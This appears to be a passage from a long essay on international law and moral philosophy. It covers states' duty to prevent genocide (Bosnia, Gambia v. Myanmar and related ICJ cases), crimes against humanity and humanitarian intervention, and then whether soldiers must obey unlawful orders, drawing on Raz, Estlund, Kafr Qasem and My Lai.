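Nearness and past ties count in this test only because they give a state influence. On the Court's approach, France's duty would have been heavy because Rwandan leaders might have listened to it. A philosopher might instead say that France owed the Tutsi more than other countries did because it had shielded the Rwandan government from scrutiny before 1994.

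Under the 2007 test, the duty arises when there is a "serious risk" of genocide, before anyone can be certain that one is under way. In her account of American decisions on Rwanda, Power quotes a Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May 1994, which warned that a finding of genocide might commit the government to "do something". Under the 2007 test, officials would gain nothing by avoiding the word. The Court did not say how probable a genocide must be for the risk to count as serious, and governments can still argue about that.

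The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. It did not find that Serbia itself had committed genocide, because the killers belonged to the Bosnian Serb army and Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the massacre. But Serbia had paid and supplied that army, its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the danger, and it could not show that it had done anything to prevent the killing.

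Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that the Court did not order Serbia to pay compensation because it found no sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's failure and the deaths. The ruling seems too generous to Serbia, since a state that does nothing can nearly always say that nobody knows what would have happened if it had acted. The Dutch Supreme Court dealt with the same uncertainty differently in 2019. Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica had made about 350 men leave their compound, although they knew that the Bosnian Serbs might kill them. The judges estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of escaping the killers if they had been given the choice to stay, and made the Netherlands pay their relatives 10% of their losses.

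### What counts as genocide

The Convention's Article II lists five acts:

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures intended to prevent births in the group
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

Any of these acts is genocide if the person who does it intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. The part must be substantial, but judges consider more than numbers. Srebrenica had about 40,000 Muslim inhabitants and refugees, some 2.9% of Bosnia's Muslims. The appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia still counted them as substantial, partly because of the town's strategic and symbolic importance.

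Judges have also read "destroy" narrowly. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) explains that the dominant interpretation requires an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically. A government that ended a people by scattering its members and banning their language would therefore commit genocide only if it also took their children or did one of the other listed acts to destroy the group physically.

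### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. Its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) concerns the operations in which Myanmar's security forces drove most of the Rohingya out of northern Rakhine State in 2017. The Gambia, a small West African country that the violence had not touched, brought the case in 2019 with the support of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The Court let the case proceed in 2022 because all parties to the Genocide Convention share a common interest in preventing and punishing genocide, according to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in the country.

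According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the Court accepted that at least 10,000 people had died and that more than 700,000 had fled to Bangladesh. About 392 villages were partly or wholly in ruins. The judges voted as follows:

| Question | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes | 9 to 6 |
| Did it break its duty to prevent genocide? | Yes | 9 to 6 |
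| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11 to 4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws that the Convention requires? | Yes | 14 to 1 |
| Did it directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14 to 1 |

Myanmar broke the duty to prevent by doing nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks alongside its forces. That failure concerned people on its own territory, beside its own soldiers, so the judgment does not settle what Bangladesh, China or the United States should have done in 2017. The duty of outside states still rests on the 2007 test, with one possible change. In 2007 the Court said that a state could be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if a genocide took place. Pavlopoulos reports in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2026) that the Court now recognises that a state may break the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide.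 The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), identifies the duty to prevent as the one subject on which the judgment clearly departs from earlier ones. If this change applies to outside states too, a government that ignores a warning could be responsible even if somebody else stops the killers in time.

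Myanmar argued in its defence that its forces had been fighting terrorists. The Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group, had attacked police and army posts, and Myanmar's representative told the Court that the country "was not obliged to remain idle". The Court agreed that the attacks had happened. But, as Amos (2026) recounts in *The Court Finally Said the Word*, it also found that soldiers had executed large numbers of men and boys, raped women, attacked children and fired on people running away. The authorities then razed the burnt villages and settled other people there. The Court concluded that much of this was inconsistent with an intention to fight insurgents. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

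### Could it have been punishment?

Soldiers seldom record an intention to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer it from what the soldiers did. The Court does so only when no other explanation is reasonable. Judges Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress thought the evidence against Myanmar did not meet that test. They had no doubt that its forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the campaign.

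About seventy people reached Bangladesh for each person killed, which gives the first of these explanations some support. That explanation fits less well with shooting at people who were already leaving. Killings can also be genocide even if most of the group escapes. At Srebrenica the Bosnian Serbs put the women and small children on buses and murdered the men, and international judges called it genocide.

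A planner would choose to explain a massacre as collective punishment, because this presents it as a harsh response to the victims' crimes. The judgment makes that defence harder to use. Milanovic stresses that, in the Court's view, someone can have several compatible intentions and still commit genocide if one of them is to destroy the group. A ruler who wants to punish a people by destroying it therefore has the necessary intention, and his belief that they deserve it is only his motive. If he announces that a people deserves to be wiped out, he also gives the judges evidence of intent that they usually lack. Collective punishment is an alternative explanation to genocide only when the punisher wants the group to suffer and submit, but not to disappear.

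Critics think the majority kept the strict test in name but relaxed it in practice. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Milanovic summarises the dissenters' complaint that the factors the majority relied on blur the line between genocide and crimes such as forced displacement. He thinks the complaint is partly accurate as a description, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, also warn that blurring the line will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protection.

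The line matters to an outside government because the Convention's duty to prevent covers only genocide. But a government does not have to settle the judges' dispute before it acts. The Court demands "fully conclusive" evidence before it holds a state responsible for genocide, while a serious risk is enough to trigger the duty to prevent. All fifteen judges could have agreed that there was such a risk in August 2017, even if they later disagreed about whether genocide had been proved.

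### Does the victims' guilt matter in law?

Article II of the Genocide Convention refers to members of a group, without requiring that they be innocent. Proof that every intended victim had committed murder would therefore be no defence, and outside states would still have to try to prevent the genocide. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 ban collective penalties against the civilians they protect in wars between states. Even in a civil war, they forbid executing captured fighters or civilians without a judgment from a regularly constituted court. Cleon's execution of the prisoners sent from Mytilene would break that rule today, unless there was a trial that Thucydides left out of his account.

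The law lets a government respond to real violence, and an army may kill rebels who are fighting it. But in Part II of the same article, Milanovic reports that the Court said a killing that is lawful in war can also be part of a genocide. Obeying the laws of war does not stop a killing from counting as one of the acts in Article II, though it may be evidence that the killer did not intend to destroy the group. Most of the Rohingya dead were already in the army's power, so Myanmar could not plausibly have defended their deaths as lawful attacks.

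Guilt matters more when survivors reach another country. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a state may not return refugees to a place where their lives are in danger because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. But the treaty excludes anyone whom there are serious reasons to suspect of a war crime, a crime against humanity or a serious non-political crime. A state could therefore refuse to recognise the 300 raiders as refugees, and the treaty would not protect them from return. A European state could put them on trial but still could not hand them to the planner, because the European Court of Human Rights does not let states send anyone to face a real risk of unlawful killing or torture, however dangerous or guilty that person is.

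### Groups the definition leaves out

When the UN General Assembly first condemned genocide in 1946, it referred to racial, religious, political and other groups. The states that drafted the Genocide Convention removed political groups after a long argument. Some delegates said that political parties, unlike nations, are not stable groups because people join and leave them too easily. This reason is weak, because people can also change their religion. Other delegates feared that governments would have to answer to foreigners for how they put down rebellions. That fear explains the omission better, but it is a poor reason for leaving out the groups that rulers most often accuse of treason.

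The definition of genocide also leaves out social classes. Stalin's officials could deport and kill peasants as kulaks without meeting it, unless they also meant to destroy a national or ethnic group. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of perhaps 1.7 million people. In 2018 a UN-backed court convicted two of their surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese minority, and one of them of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim people. Most of the dead were ordinary Cambodians from outside these groups, whom the regime worked or starved to death or executed as enemies, and the court treated their deaths as crimes against humanity.

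The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines crimes against humanity as certain acts that people knowingly commit as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The attack must follow the policy of a state or organisation. One of these acts is extermination, which means killing people as part of a mass killing of civilians, including by depriving them of food or medicine in order to destroy part of a population. Prosecutors do not have to prove an intention to destroy a particular kind of group. Another is persecution, which means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the identity of their group. The Statute's list of forbidden grounds includes politics but not class, though it ends with any other ground universally recognised as impermissible under international law.

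A planner could kill the same 1,000 inhabitants of the imaginary town for different reasons, and his reason could change the name of the crime:

| Whom he marks for death, and why | Genocide? | Crime against humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because they belong to an ethnic minority | Yes, if he means to destroy a substantial part of the minority | Yes, extermination and persecution |
| Everyone, because the town supports the opposition | No | Yes, extermination and persecution |
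| Everyone, because the town raided a village | Probably not, unless the raid is a pretext for attacking an ethnic or similar group | Yes, extermination |
| The 300 raiders, who have given up their weapons | No, for the same reason | Probably, if he kills them as part of a wider attack on civilians |

The deaths in the first three rows are equally numerous and undeserved, so it is hard to see why other states should have a duty to act only in the first case. Defenders of the narrow definition can answer that genocide does further harm by ending a people. That may justify a separate name for the crime, but it does not explain why other states should be free to ignore the other two.

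### Preventing crimes against humanity

No treaty in force creates a general duty to prevent crimes against humanity, but several narrower rules apply. Human rights treaties oblige a state to protect the lives of people within its jurisdiction. In wartime, the parties to the Geneva Conventions promise to "ensure respect" for them. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as a duty to use influence over other countries' armies as well, but the United States disagrees. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded that states must cooperate by lawful means to end serious breaches of the most basic rules of international law and must not help maintain the results.

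The Commission completed a draft treaty on crimes against humanity in 2019. One article repeats the promise "to prevent and to punish" from the Genocide Convention, and the Commission's commentary uses the 2007 judgment to explain it. Another article describes prevention mainly as laws and other measures in territory under a state's own jurisdiction, and cooperation between states. Some governments opposed negotiations for years, but in December 2024 the General Assembly agreed to hold a conference on the treaty, with sessions in 2028 and 2029. The conference's most important decision for bystander states will be whether they must use their influence abroad when another government plans to exterminate its political opponents.

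At the 2005 UN World Summit, governments accepted, as a political commitment, that each state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. This covers mass killings of people for their class or politics. Governments also said the international community should use peaceful means to help protect populations. If those means failed and a government was manifestly failing to protect its people, states were "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case.

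In the 2005 World Summit Outcome, states said they were "prepared" to take collective action through the Security Council, which is not a promise to act. The document leaves the Council free to do nothing, and it is not a treaty. Supporters of the responsibility to protect reply that a government can no longer claim that the massacre of its own citizens is nobody else's business. That is a gain, but the victims cannot enforce it.

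### When may states use force?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Council may authorise force to stop a massacre, as it did in Libya in March 2011, when ten members voted in favour and five abstained. NATO's bombing then helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China complained that NATO had gone beyond its mandate, and both later vetoed resolutions on Syria.

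The Genocide Convention does not let states bypass a Security Council veto. In 2007 the Court said that each state may act only within the limits of international law. A neighbour with a strong army therefore has to use its influence, send warnings, stop selling weapons and press the Council to act, but the duty to prevent does not entitle it to invade. The Convention lets any party ask the UN's organs to take action, but this is of little use when a permanent member of the Council protects the planner. Amos writes that China and Russia have shielded Myanmar's generals there for years. The Court's judgment in The Gambia's case against Myanmar is binding, but if Myanmar ignores it, The Gambia must go to the same Council.

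Some governments believe there is an exception to the requirement for Security Council approval. Britain holds that a state may use limited force without it to relieve extreme and large-scale suffering, if the evidence is convincing and nothing else will work. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia without that approval in 1999, an independent commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Most states reject any such right. The African Union's members instead agreed in advance, in its founding treaty, that the Union may intervene in any of them to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

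The case for an exception is strongest when a veto is all that protects the killers. The case against it became much easier to make in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and claimed to be saving people in the east from genocide. Ukraine asked the Court to declare the accusation false. In an early order, the judges doubted that the Convention authorised a state to use force on another's territory to prevent an alleged genocide. In 2024 they decided that they had no jurisdiction under the Convention to rule on the invasion itself, but they kept the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide. An attacker can evidently use the duty to rescue one population as an excuse for killing another. A legal exception would need some independent check on the accusation, and the Council, despite its faults, is the only body that states have agreed on.

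### Cases against outside states

No court has yet held a state responsible for failing to prevent a genocide when its links to the killers were weaker than Serbia's links to the Bosnian Serbs. In a case filed in March 2024, Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to apply the duty to Germany, arguing that Germany knew of a serious risk of genocide in Gaza and still supplied arms to Israel. Germany replies that it checks each export licence against international law, and that nearly all the licences were for general military equipment rather than weapons of war. It also objects that the judges cannot rule on its conduct without first judging Israel, which is not a party to the case. The Court refused by fifteen votes to one to order emergency measures, noting that the value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. It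 also declined to dismiss the case, which is still pending.

Germany's objection is strong if Nicaragua has to prove that Israel committed genocide. It is weaker if a state can break its duty by ignoring a serious risk, so the change that Pavlopoulos describes could matter a great deal. South Africa's separate case against Israel may settle whether it committed genocide, but Amos does not expect a final ruling for years. South Africa alleges that Israel's campaign in Gaza shows an intent to destroy the Palestinians there. Israel rejects the charge and says it is defending itself against Hamas, which attacked it in October 2023. Milanovic sees an important difference from Myanmar, because most of the deaths in Gaza happened during the fighting.

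Sudan brought a case accusing the United Arab Emirates of arming a militia that was killing the Masalit, an ethnic group in Darfur. The Emirates denied it, and pointed out that they had refused to accept the Court's jurisdiction over such disputes when they joined the Convention. In May 2025 the Court removed the case from its list without examining the accusation. The United States and China have made similar reservations. They have the same duty to prevent genocide as other states, and perhaps the greatest capacity to do it, but another state cannot take them to the Court under the Convention unless they agree.

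### What must an individual do?

The Convention's duty to prevent binds states, so a private citizen does not break it by staying at home. International criminal law punishes people who take part in mass killing, incite it or help it. It punishes a failure to act mainly in commanders and other superiors who do not restrain the people under them, and it does not accept an order to commit genocide as a defence. For the ferryman's duties, one has to look at the ordinary law of his own country:

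| Place | What a bystander must do | Maximum penalty for not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| France | Prevent a serious attack on someone, or help a person in danger, if he can do it without risk to himself or others | Usually five years in prison and a €75,000 fine |
| Germany | Give necessary help in an accident or emergency, if this can reasonably be expected of him | One year in prison |
| Germany | Warn the authorities or the people threatened if he credibly learns of a planned murder or genocide in time to avert it | Usually five years in prison |
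| Vermont, in the United States | Give reasonable help to someone in grave physical danger, unless others are already helping or it would put him at risk | A $100 fine |
| England | Nothing, unless he has a special responsibility, for example as a parent or because he created the danger | None |

A ferryman who stayed in bed instead of helping could go to prison in France but not in England. In Vermont he could face a small fine, though he might avoid it if he knew that another ferryman was already making the crossing. None of these laws makes an exception for victims who deserve their fate. Germany's duty to report planned crimes fits a planned mass killing best, because it requires only a warning, which the bystander can give directly to the target group if the authorities are planning the killing.

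English law has resisted a general duty to rescue partly because it is hard to say where the duty would stop. Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a criminal code for British India in the 1830s, imagined a surgeon in Calcutta who refuses to travel hundreds of miles to treat a patient in Meerut, though no one else in India could save the patient. Macaulay did not think the surgeon should be guilty of murder. The French and German laws avoid this problem by making failure to help a separate, lesser crime and limiting it to cases where help is easy. That limit also makes them nearly useless against a distant massacre, because a person who reads about a planned killing on another continent can seldom prevent it by acting at once, and no prosecutor will charge millions of newspaper readers for failing to act.

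A rescuer can even commit a crime by helping. If the river is a border, the ferryman may be guilty of helping people to enter a country illegally. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that the principle of fraternity protects people who help migrants inside the country for humanitarian reasons, but it did not extend this protection to helping migrants cross the border. A ferryman who brought the townspeople into France would probably have to plead necessity, the defence that he broke the law to save someone from immediate danger.

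## Does it matter that a lawful authority gave the order?

People who carry out a mass killing usually say that somebody with the right to command them told them to do it, whereas a ferryman who pleads necessity admits that he broke the law and asks a court to excuse him. Suppose the elected president of the country where the town lies plans the killing, and his generals send a nineteen-year-old conscript to help shoot the inhabitants. The conscript has heard on the radio that the town massacred a village. He cannot investigate this himself, and people who know far more than he does have made the decision. It is not absurd for him to think that he should obey.

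### The case for deference

People who put their own conscience above lawful orders are sometimes badly wrong. Tyler (1990) points out in *The Social Psychology of Authority* that opponents of desegregation in the American South of the 1960s were acting on their own moral views when they defied legitimate orders and bombed and murdered people. Soldiers have further reasons to obey. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* explains that volunteers have promised to follow orders, knowing that some may be unjust, and that a democracy needs soldiers who will carry out its decisions.

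The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of why anyone should follow an order he disagrees with. He called it the service conception, because on his view authorities earn obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do. His main test is whether a person would do this better by following the authority's instructions than by relying on his own judgment. An air traffic controller passes the test because every pilot has a reason to avoid collisions, and she can see all the aircraft while each pilot sees only a few. Her instruction replaces the pilot's own judgment, so he should follow it even if he would have chosen another course. She will sometimes be wrong, but pilots who obeyed only when they agreed with her would crash more often.

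Raz added a condition, which *The Service Conception* calls the independence condition, that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker has no authority over whom you marry, even if she would choose better than you. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz later modified parts of the theory and defended it against some of its critics.

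David Estlund's *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) makes a bolder argument, because it applies even to someone who knows the order is a mistake. Estlund imagines a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury has convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors were honest. Jason could let the prisoner escape without anyone knowing he meant to. Estlund thinks Jason may protest but must then keep the man in jail, because a responsible process has already dealt with the question of guilt. He extends the argument to an executioner, assuming that the death penalty is sometimes just, and then to a soldier whose government has honestly but wrongly concluded that its war is just. In his view, the person who carries out the punishment or fights the war does not act wrongly, even though its victims are wronged.

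Estlund attaches strict conditions to this. Under his honest mistake standard, the order must come from a procedure that makes a fair and competent effort to find the truth. If citizens simply voted on whom they would like to see in prison, a jailer would have no duty to lock up the person they chose, even if every vote counted equally. An order also carries no weight if it is not even close to what would be just on the authority's own version of the facts, so nobody may boil a prisoner in oil, however guilty he is. The same is true if that version of the facts is not even close to reasonable.

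McMahan denies that an executioner has a duty to carry out the sentence when he knows the prisoner is innocent, and holds that nobody may execute such a person. Estlund replies that his opponents must either tell jailers to ignore verdicts they know are wrong too, or explain why execution differs from imprisonment. One explanation is that a jailer who obeys leaves time for a court to correct its mistake. Estlund stipulates that nobody will ever clear the man in his example, but a real executioner cannot know that a prisoner will never be cleared.

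### Testing the order

Raz's test depends on how well the conscript would do by obeying orders of this kind. He has a strong reason not to kill people who have done nothing wrong. If he obeys, he helps to kill 700 of them along with the 300 raiders. If he never shoots unarmed people who are in his power, he kills none of them, and at worst some murderers live until a court can try them. The government may know more than he does about the raid, but he knows as well as it does that a four-year-old took no part in it.

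In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz compared two errors in adding a long column of numbers. A total that is wrong by thousands may go unnoticed until somebody repeats the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at once that the total is wrong, though the error may be tiny. Raz did not decide whether people may disregard an authority's clear mistakes, but he observed that doing so would not make the authority useless, because people can find such mistakes without redoing its work. An order to shoot children as punishment for a raid is both a huge mistake and an obvious one.

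The order fails Estlund's conditions too. Nobody has tried the inhabitants, so the conscript cannot rely on someone else having settled whether they are guilty. An open debate in parliament would not solve this, because even a calm and honest debate about whether the town attacked the village would not establish who took part. Athens held two debates about Mytilene, but Cleon urged the citizens to act on their anger, which is closer to a vote on preferences than to a trial. Estlund's conditions also allow only a limited range of error, and killing children is not close to a just punishment for their parents' crime, so the order would fail whatever a debate concluded.

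Estlund's argument does support one order that the planner might give. If a fair court had tried each of the 300 raiders and sentenced them to death under an existing law, an executioner might have a duty to carry out the sentences, even if she thought the court had made a mistake about one of them. Her duty would come from the trials, and a planner who held such trials would be punishing individuals for what each one did instead of carrying out a mass killing.

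Other contributors to this debate give the planner even less support. Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, thinks that members of a legitimate state acting in good faith have some duty to fight when ordered, but that stronger reasons can override it when the war is unjust. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that neither he nor Estlund adequately separates the gravely wrong orders that bind soldiers from those that do not. It adds that even traditionalists, who think soldiers must fight in unjust wars, require them to obey only orders that respect the rules of fighting, which forbid attacks on civilians. Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, now stresses that everyone should hope some unjust wars succeed, so their commanders need the obedience of soldiers who disagree. That argument does not extend to a massacre, because nobody should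 hope that one succeeds.

Estlund allows that a soldier may have to attack a civilian whom his commanders wrongly but reasonably take for a fighter. A gunner firing at a building ten miles away may have to rely on what his commanders tell him, but the conscript has the victims in front of him and can see that they are unarmed.

### Three verdicts on an authority

An outsider who learns of the order may conclude that it binds no one, that the government has lost its general right to be obeyed, or that the person who gave it deserves blame. These are separate judgments. Kutz discusses Jose, a soldier who obeys an order to fight in an unjust war, and similarly separates the questions of whether Jose was justified, whether he had a duty to obey, whether he is culpable and whether a court may punish him.

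| Case | Does the order bind? | Has the authority lost its general right to be obeyed? | Is the person who gave the order to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair court jails an innocent man | Yes, on Estlund's view | No | No |
| A minister orders a murderer's lawful arrest out of spite | Yes | No | Yes, for his motive |
| Forged reports lead a commander to order an attack on a school, and a soldier sees the children | No | No | Only if he was careless |
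| An officer orders his men to shoot prisoners, and the army arrests him | No | The officer has, but the army has not | Yes |
| A government orders the killing of a town and persists when officials object | No | At least over the police, the army and anything that helps the killing | Yes |

The content of the planner's order is enough to show that it is not binding, and nearly enough to prove that he is to blame. A commander who attacks a school by mistake can point to a belief that would have excused him if it had been true, but no fact about the raid would make it right to shoot the town's children as a punishment. The planner might still be excused if he is insane or if someone is threatening to kill his family. Lewis, who thought that people are guilty only when they do what they believe is wrong, would also excuse a planner who sincerely believed in collective guilt.

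It is harder to say whether the state keeps its authority in other matters. Raz's account allows it to, because he thought authority could vary by person and by subject matter. In one of his examples, a person who has lived beside a river all his life may not be subject to the state's authority over navigation on it, though he is in other matters. Similarly, citizens under a government that has ordered a massacre may still have to pay for hospitals and stop at red lights, since traffic still needs rules.

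Locke took a harsher view, writing that rulers who try to destroy their people's lives, liberties or property put themselves in a state of war with them, and that the people then owe them no further obedience. This is most convincing for the target group, since nobody in the town owes anything to a government that is about to kill them. Citizens outside the town might still obey most laws, but they would have to reconsider orders that used to be harmless, because a clerk who compiles a list of addresses or a railway worker who prepares a train may now be helping the killers.

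The order is also evidence about how the government makes decisions. Suppose the conscript is 95% sure that his government is honest and careful. He thinks an honest government would give such an order, through some terrible blunder, in one war out of a thousand, while a murderous government would give it in one war out of twenty. After hearing the order, he should be only 28% sure that his government is honest. If it cancels the order and dismisses the people responsible, as Athens partly did in sending the second galley, he may regain some trust. If he had begun 99.99% sure, he would still be 99.5% sure after hearing the order. This helps explain how people who regard an authority as beyond doubt, as many believers regard God, can hear such a command and keep their trust.

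### The law of superior orders

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a soldier can answer a criminal charge by saying he was following orders. *Paradoxes in Responsibility Attribution* (Hamilton, 1976) describes two extreme rules. One holds only the superior who gave the order responsible, while the other, which the French called the doctrine of intelligent bayonets, always holds the soldier responsible. Most countries chose a compromise in which a soldier is guilty if the order was manifestly illegal, or if a reasonable man would have known it was. Hamilton thought this still protected obedient soldiers a great deal, and that Israel and West Germany came closest to holding them fully responsible.

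The Nuremberg charter ruled out superior orders as a defence but let the judges reduce a sentence on that ground. In 1950 the International Law Commission restated the law of the trial in seven principles. Under Principle IV, an order from a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". That condition may excuse a soldier who would be shot for refusing, but not one who would only be reprimanded.

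Judges have disagreed about whether a threat of death excuses a soldier who kills innocent people. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, admitted shooting about seventy prisoners from Srebrenica, but said his commander had threatened to have him shot with them if he refused. In 1997 the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided by three votes to two that such a threat is not a complete defence, though it can reduce the sentence. Erdemović was sentenced to five years in prison. The majority's position is close to that of the Talmudic rabbi Rava, who told a man to let himself be killed rather than obey his governor's order to kill.

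The best-known test for an order that a soldier must refuse comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, as war with Egypt began, Israeli border police brought forward the curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border to 5 p.m. They told the head of Kafr Qasem about half an hour beforehand, when many villagers were still working elsewhere. The battalion commander, Major Shmuel Malinki, had ordered his men to shoot anyone outside after the curfew, including workers who could not have heard of it. One platoon stopped villagers coming home on bicycles and carts and killed 48 people, almost half of them children. Officers in other villages received the same order but held their fire.

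A military court convicted eight of the men in 1958. Its presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, wrote that a manifestly unlawful order is one over which a warning flies like a black flag, reading "Prohibited!" He meant an illegality that any soldier would see unless his eye was blind or his heart was corrupt, not a technical fault that only lawyers would notice. This is close to the clear mistake in Raz's example, since a soldier can recognise it without knowing how his superiors reached their decision. The punishments were light. All eight men were free by 1960, and a court convicted the brigade commander above Malinki only of exceeding his authority and gave him a token fine.

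Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows the defence of superior orders only if the accused had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Under the same article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The conscript therefore cannot use this defence if he joins an attack on the whole town. A soldier accused of an isolated war crime might be able to, which some lawyers, including Paola Gaeta, consider a retreat from Nuremberg.

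The defence protects a subordinate who makes an understandable mistake about a doubtful order, but it gives him no advance guidance on which orders are doubtful. In November 2025 six members of the US Congress published a video urging soldiers to disobey illegal orders, and a public quarrel followed. Maurer (2026) argues in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that, without clear definitions, commanders risk issuing unlawful orders and troops risk obeying them.

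### My Lai

On the evening of 15 March 1968, a company of American soldiers in Vietnam held a funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap. Afterwards their commander, Captain Ernest Medina, briefed them on the next day's attack on a hamlet called My Lai 4. According to Famous Trials, he told them that an enemy battalion was nearby, that the women and children would have left by seven in the morning, and that they could expect to meet only the enemy. He told them to burn the houses, shoot the livestock and poison the wells. Some of the men understood him to mean that they should kill everyone they found, but what he ordered remains in dispute.

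*The My Lai Massacre*, the opening chapter of Kelman and Hamilton's (1989) book on crimes of obedience, reconstructs the killings. The soldiers landed at about half past seven and found old men, women and children. By eight o'clock nobody they met was armed or aggressive. They killed as many as 500 people and captured three weapons. Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, told Private Paul Meadlo, who was guarding a group of villagers, that Meadlo knew "what to do with" them. When Calley came back and found them alive, he said he wanted them dead and began to fire. Meadlo fired too, crying. Calley's men then herded about seventy-five more people towards a ditch and shot them there.

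Even if Medina's order to attack was binding when the helicopters took off, it rested on the belief that the women and children would be gone, and the soldiers could see within minutes that they were not. Estlund allows for a possible exception to the jailer's duty when the jailer has seen for himself that the prisoner is innocent, and the men at My Lai had that kind of evidence about the babies in front of them.

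At his trial Calley said the army had taught him to assume that all orders were legal, and to carry out a doubtful one first and complain afterwards. He had not distinguished between men, women and children, he said, because "they were all classified the same". The judge, Colonel Reid Kennedy, told the jury that "the obedience of a soldier is not the obedience of an automaton". He instructed them that an unlawful order would excuse Calley unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known, and that an order to kill unresisting people in the soldiers' custody would be illegal.

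Some of Calley's own men refused to kill, which showed that ordinary sense was enough to judge the order. When Meadlo shouted at Private James Dursi to shoot, Dursi answered, "I can't! I won't!" Ronald Grzesik testified that he refused when Calley told him to "finish them off". Kelman and Hamilton observe that an officer could hardly claim to be less able than his men to judge an order. A jury of combat veterans convicted Calley of murdering at least twenty-two people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the test should have been whether a person of the most ordinary understanding would have recognised the order as illegal. The appeal judges upheld the conviction in 1973, and the lead opinion held that killing infants and unarmed captives was illegal by any such standard.

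Calley's life sentence was reduced to twenty years and then ten, and he spent three years confined, mostly in his own apartment. The courts convicted nobody else. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who planned the operation and died that June, had told his officers that civilians would be away at market, and apparently never said what to do if civilians were there. An army inquiry found that his silence could have led soldiers to think they were allowed to fire at anyone. A commander can therefore deserve blame for a massacre he never ordered. Tyler adds that vague instructions reward ambitious subordinates who guess at what their superiors want.

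### From refusing to stopping one's own side

Dursi's refusal saved nobody, because Meadlo and Calley went on firing. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot flying over the hamlet, did more. He dropped smoke markers beside wounded civilians so that the soldiers below could treat them, but the soldiers killed them instead. He reported the killings by radio. Then he saw people still moving in the ditch and landed. He also found villagers hiding in a bunker with American soldiers approaching. He told his crew to aim at the Americans and to fire if they shot the villagers. He called in other helicopters and stood between the soldiers and the villagers until the helicopters had taken the villagers away. Later he went back to the ditch and rescued a child from under the bodies.

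Current Affairs' *What Courage Is* (2018) says Thompson had to be ready to kill other Americans to save Vietnamese lives. Secretorum's *Us vs. Them at My Lai* quotes him saying more than twenty years later that the soldiers "were the enemy at that time". Under Maimonides' rule the soldiers were pursuers, and Thompson followed the rule by trying lesser means before threatening to kill them. He did not have to carry out the threat.

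A soldier must refuse to shoot prisoners even at great risk to himself, but such a risk can release him from a duty to stop his comrades from shooting them. Dursi, alone on the ground among armed and frantic men, probably had no duty to turn his rifle on Calley. He would have had a duty to send a warning or a radio message if he could have sent one safely. Medina had a far stronger duty to intervene, since he could have ended the killing with an order. He later claimed he had told Calley "enough for today" after Thompson's complaint reached him.

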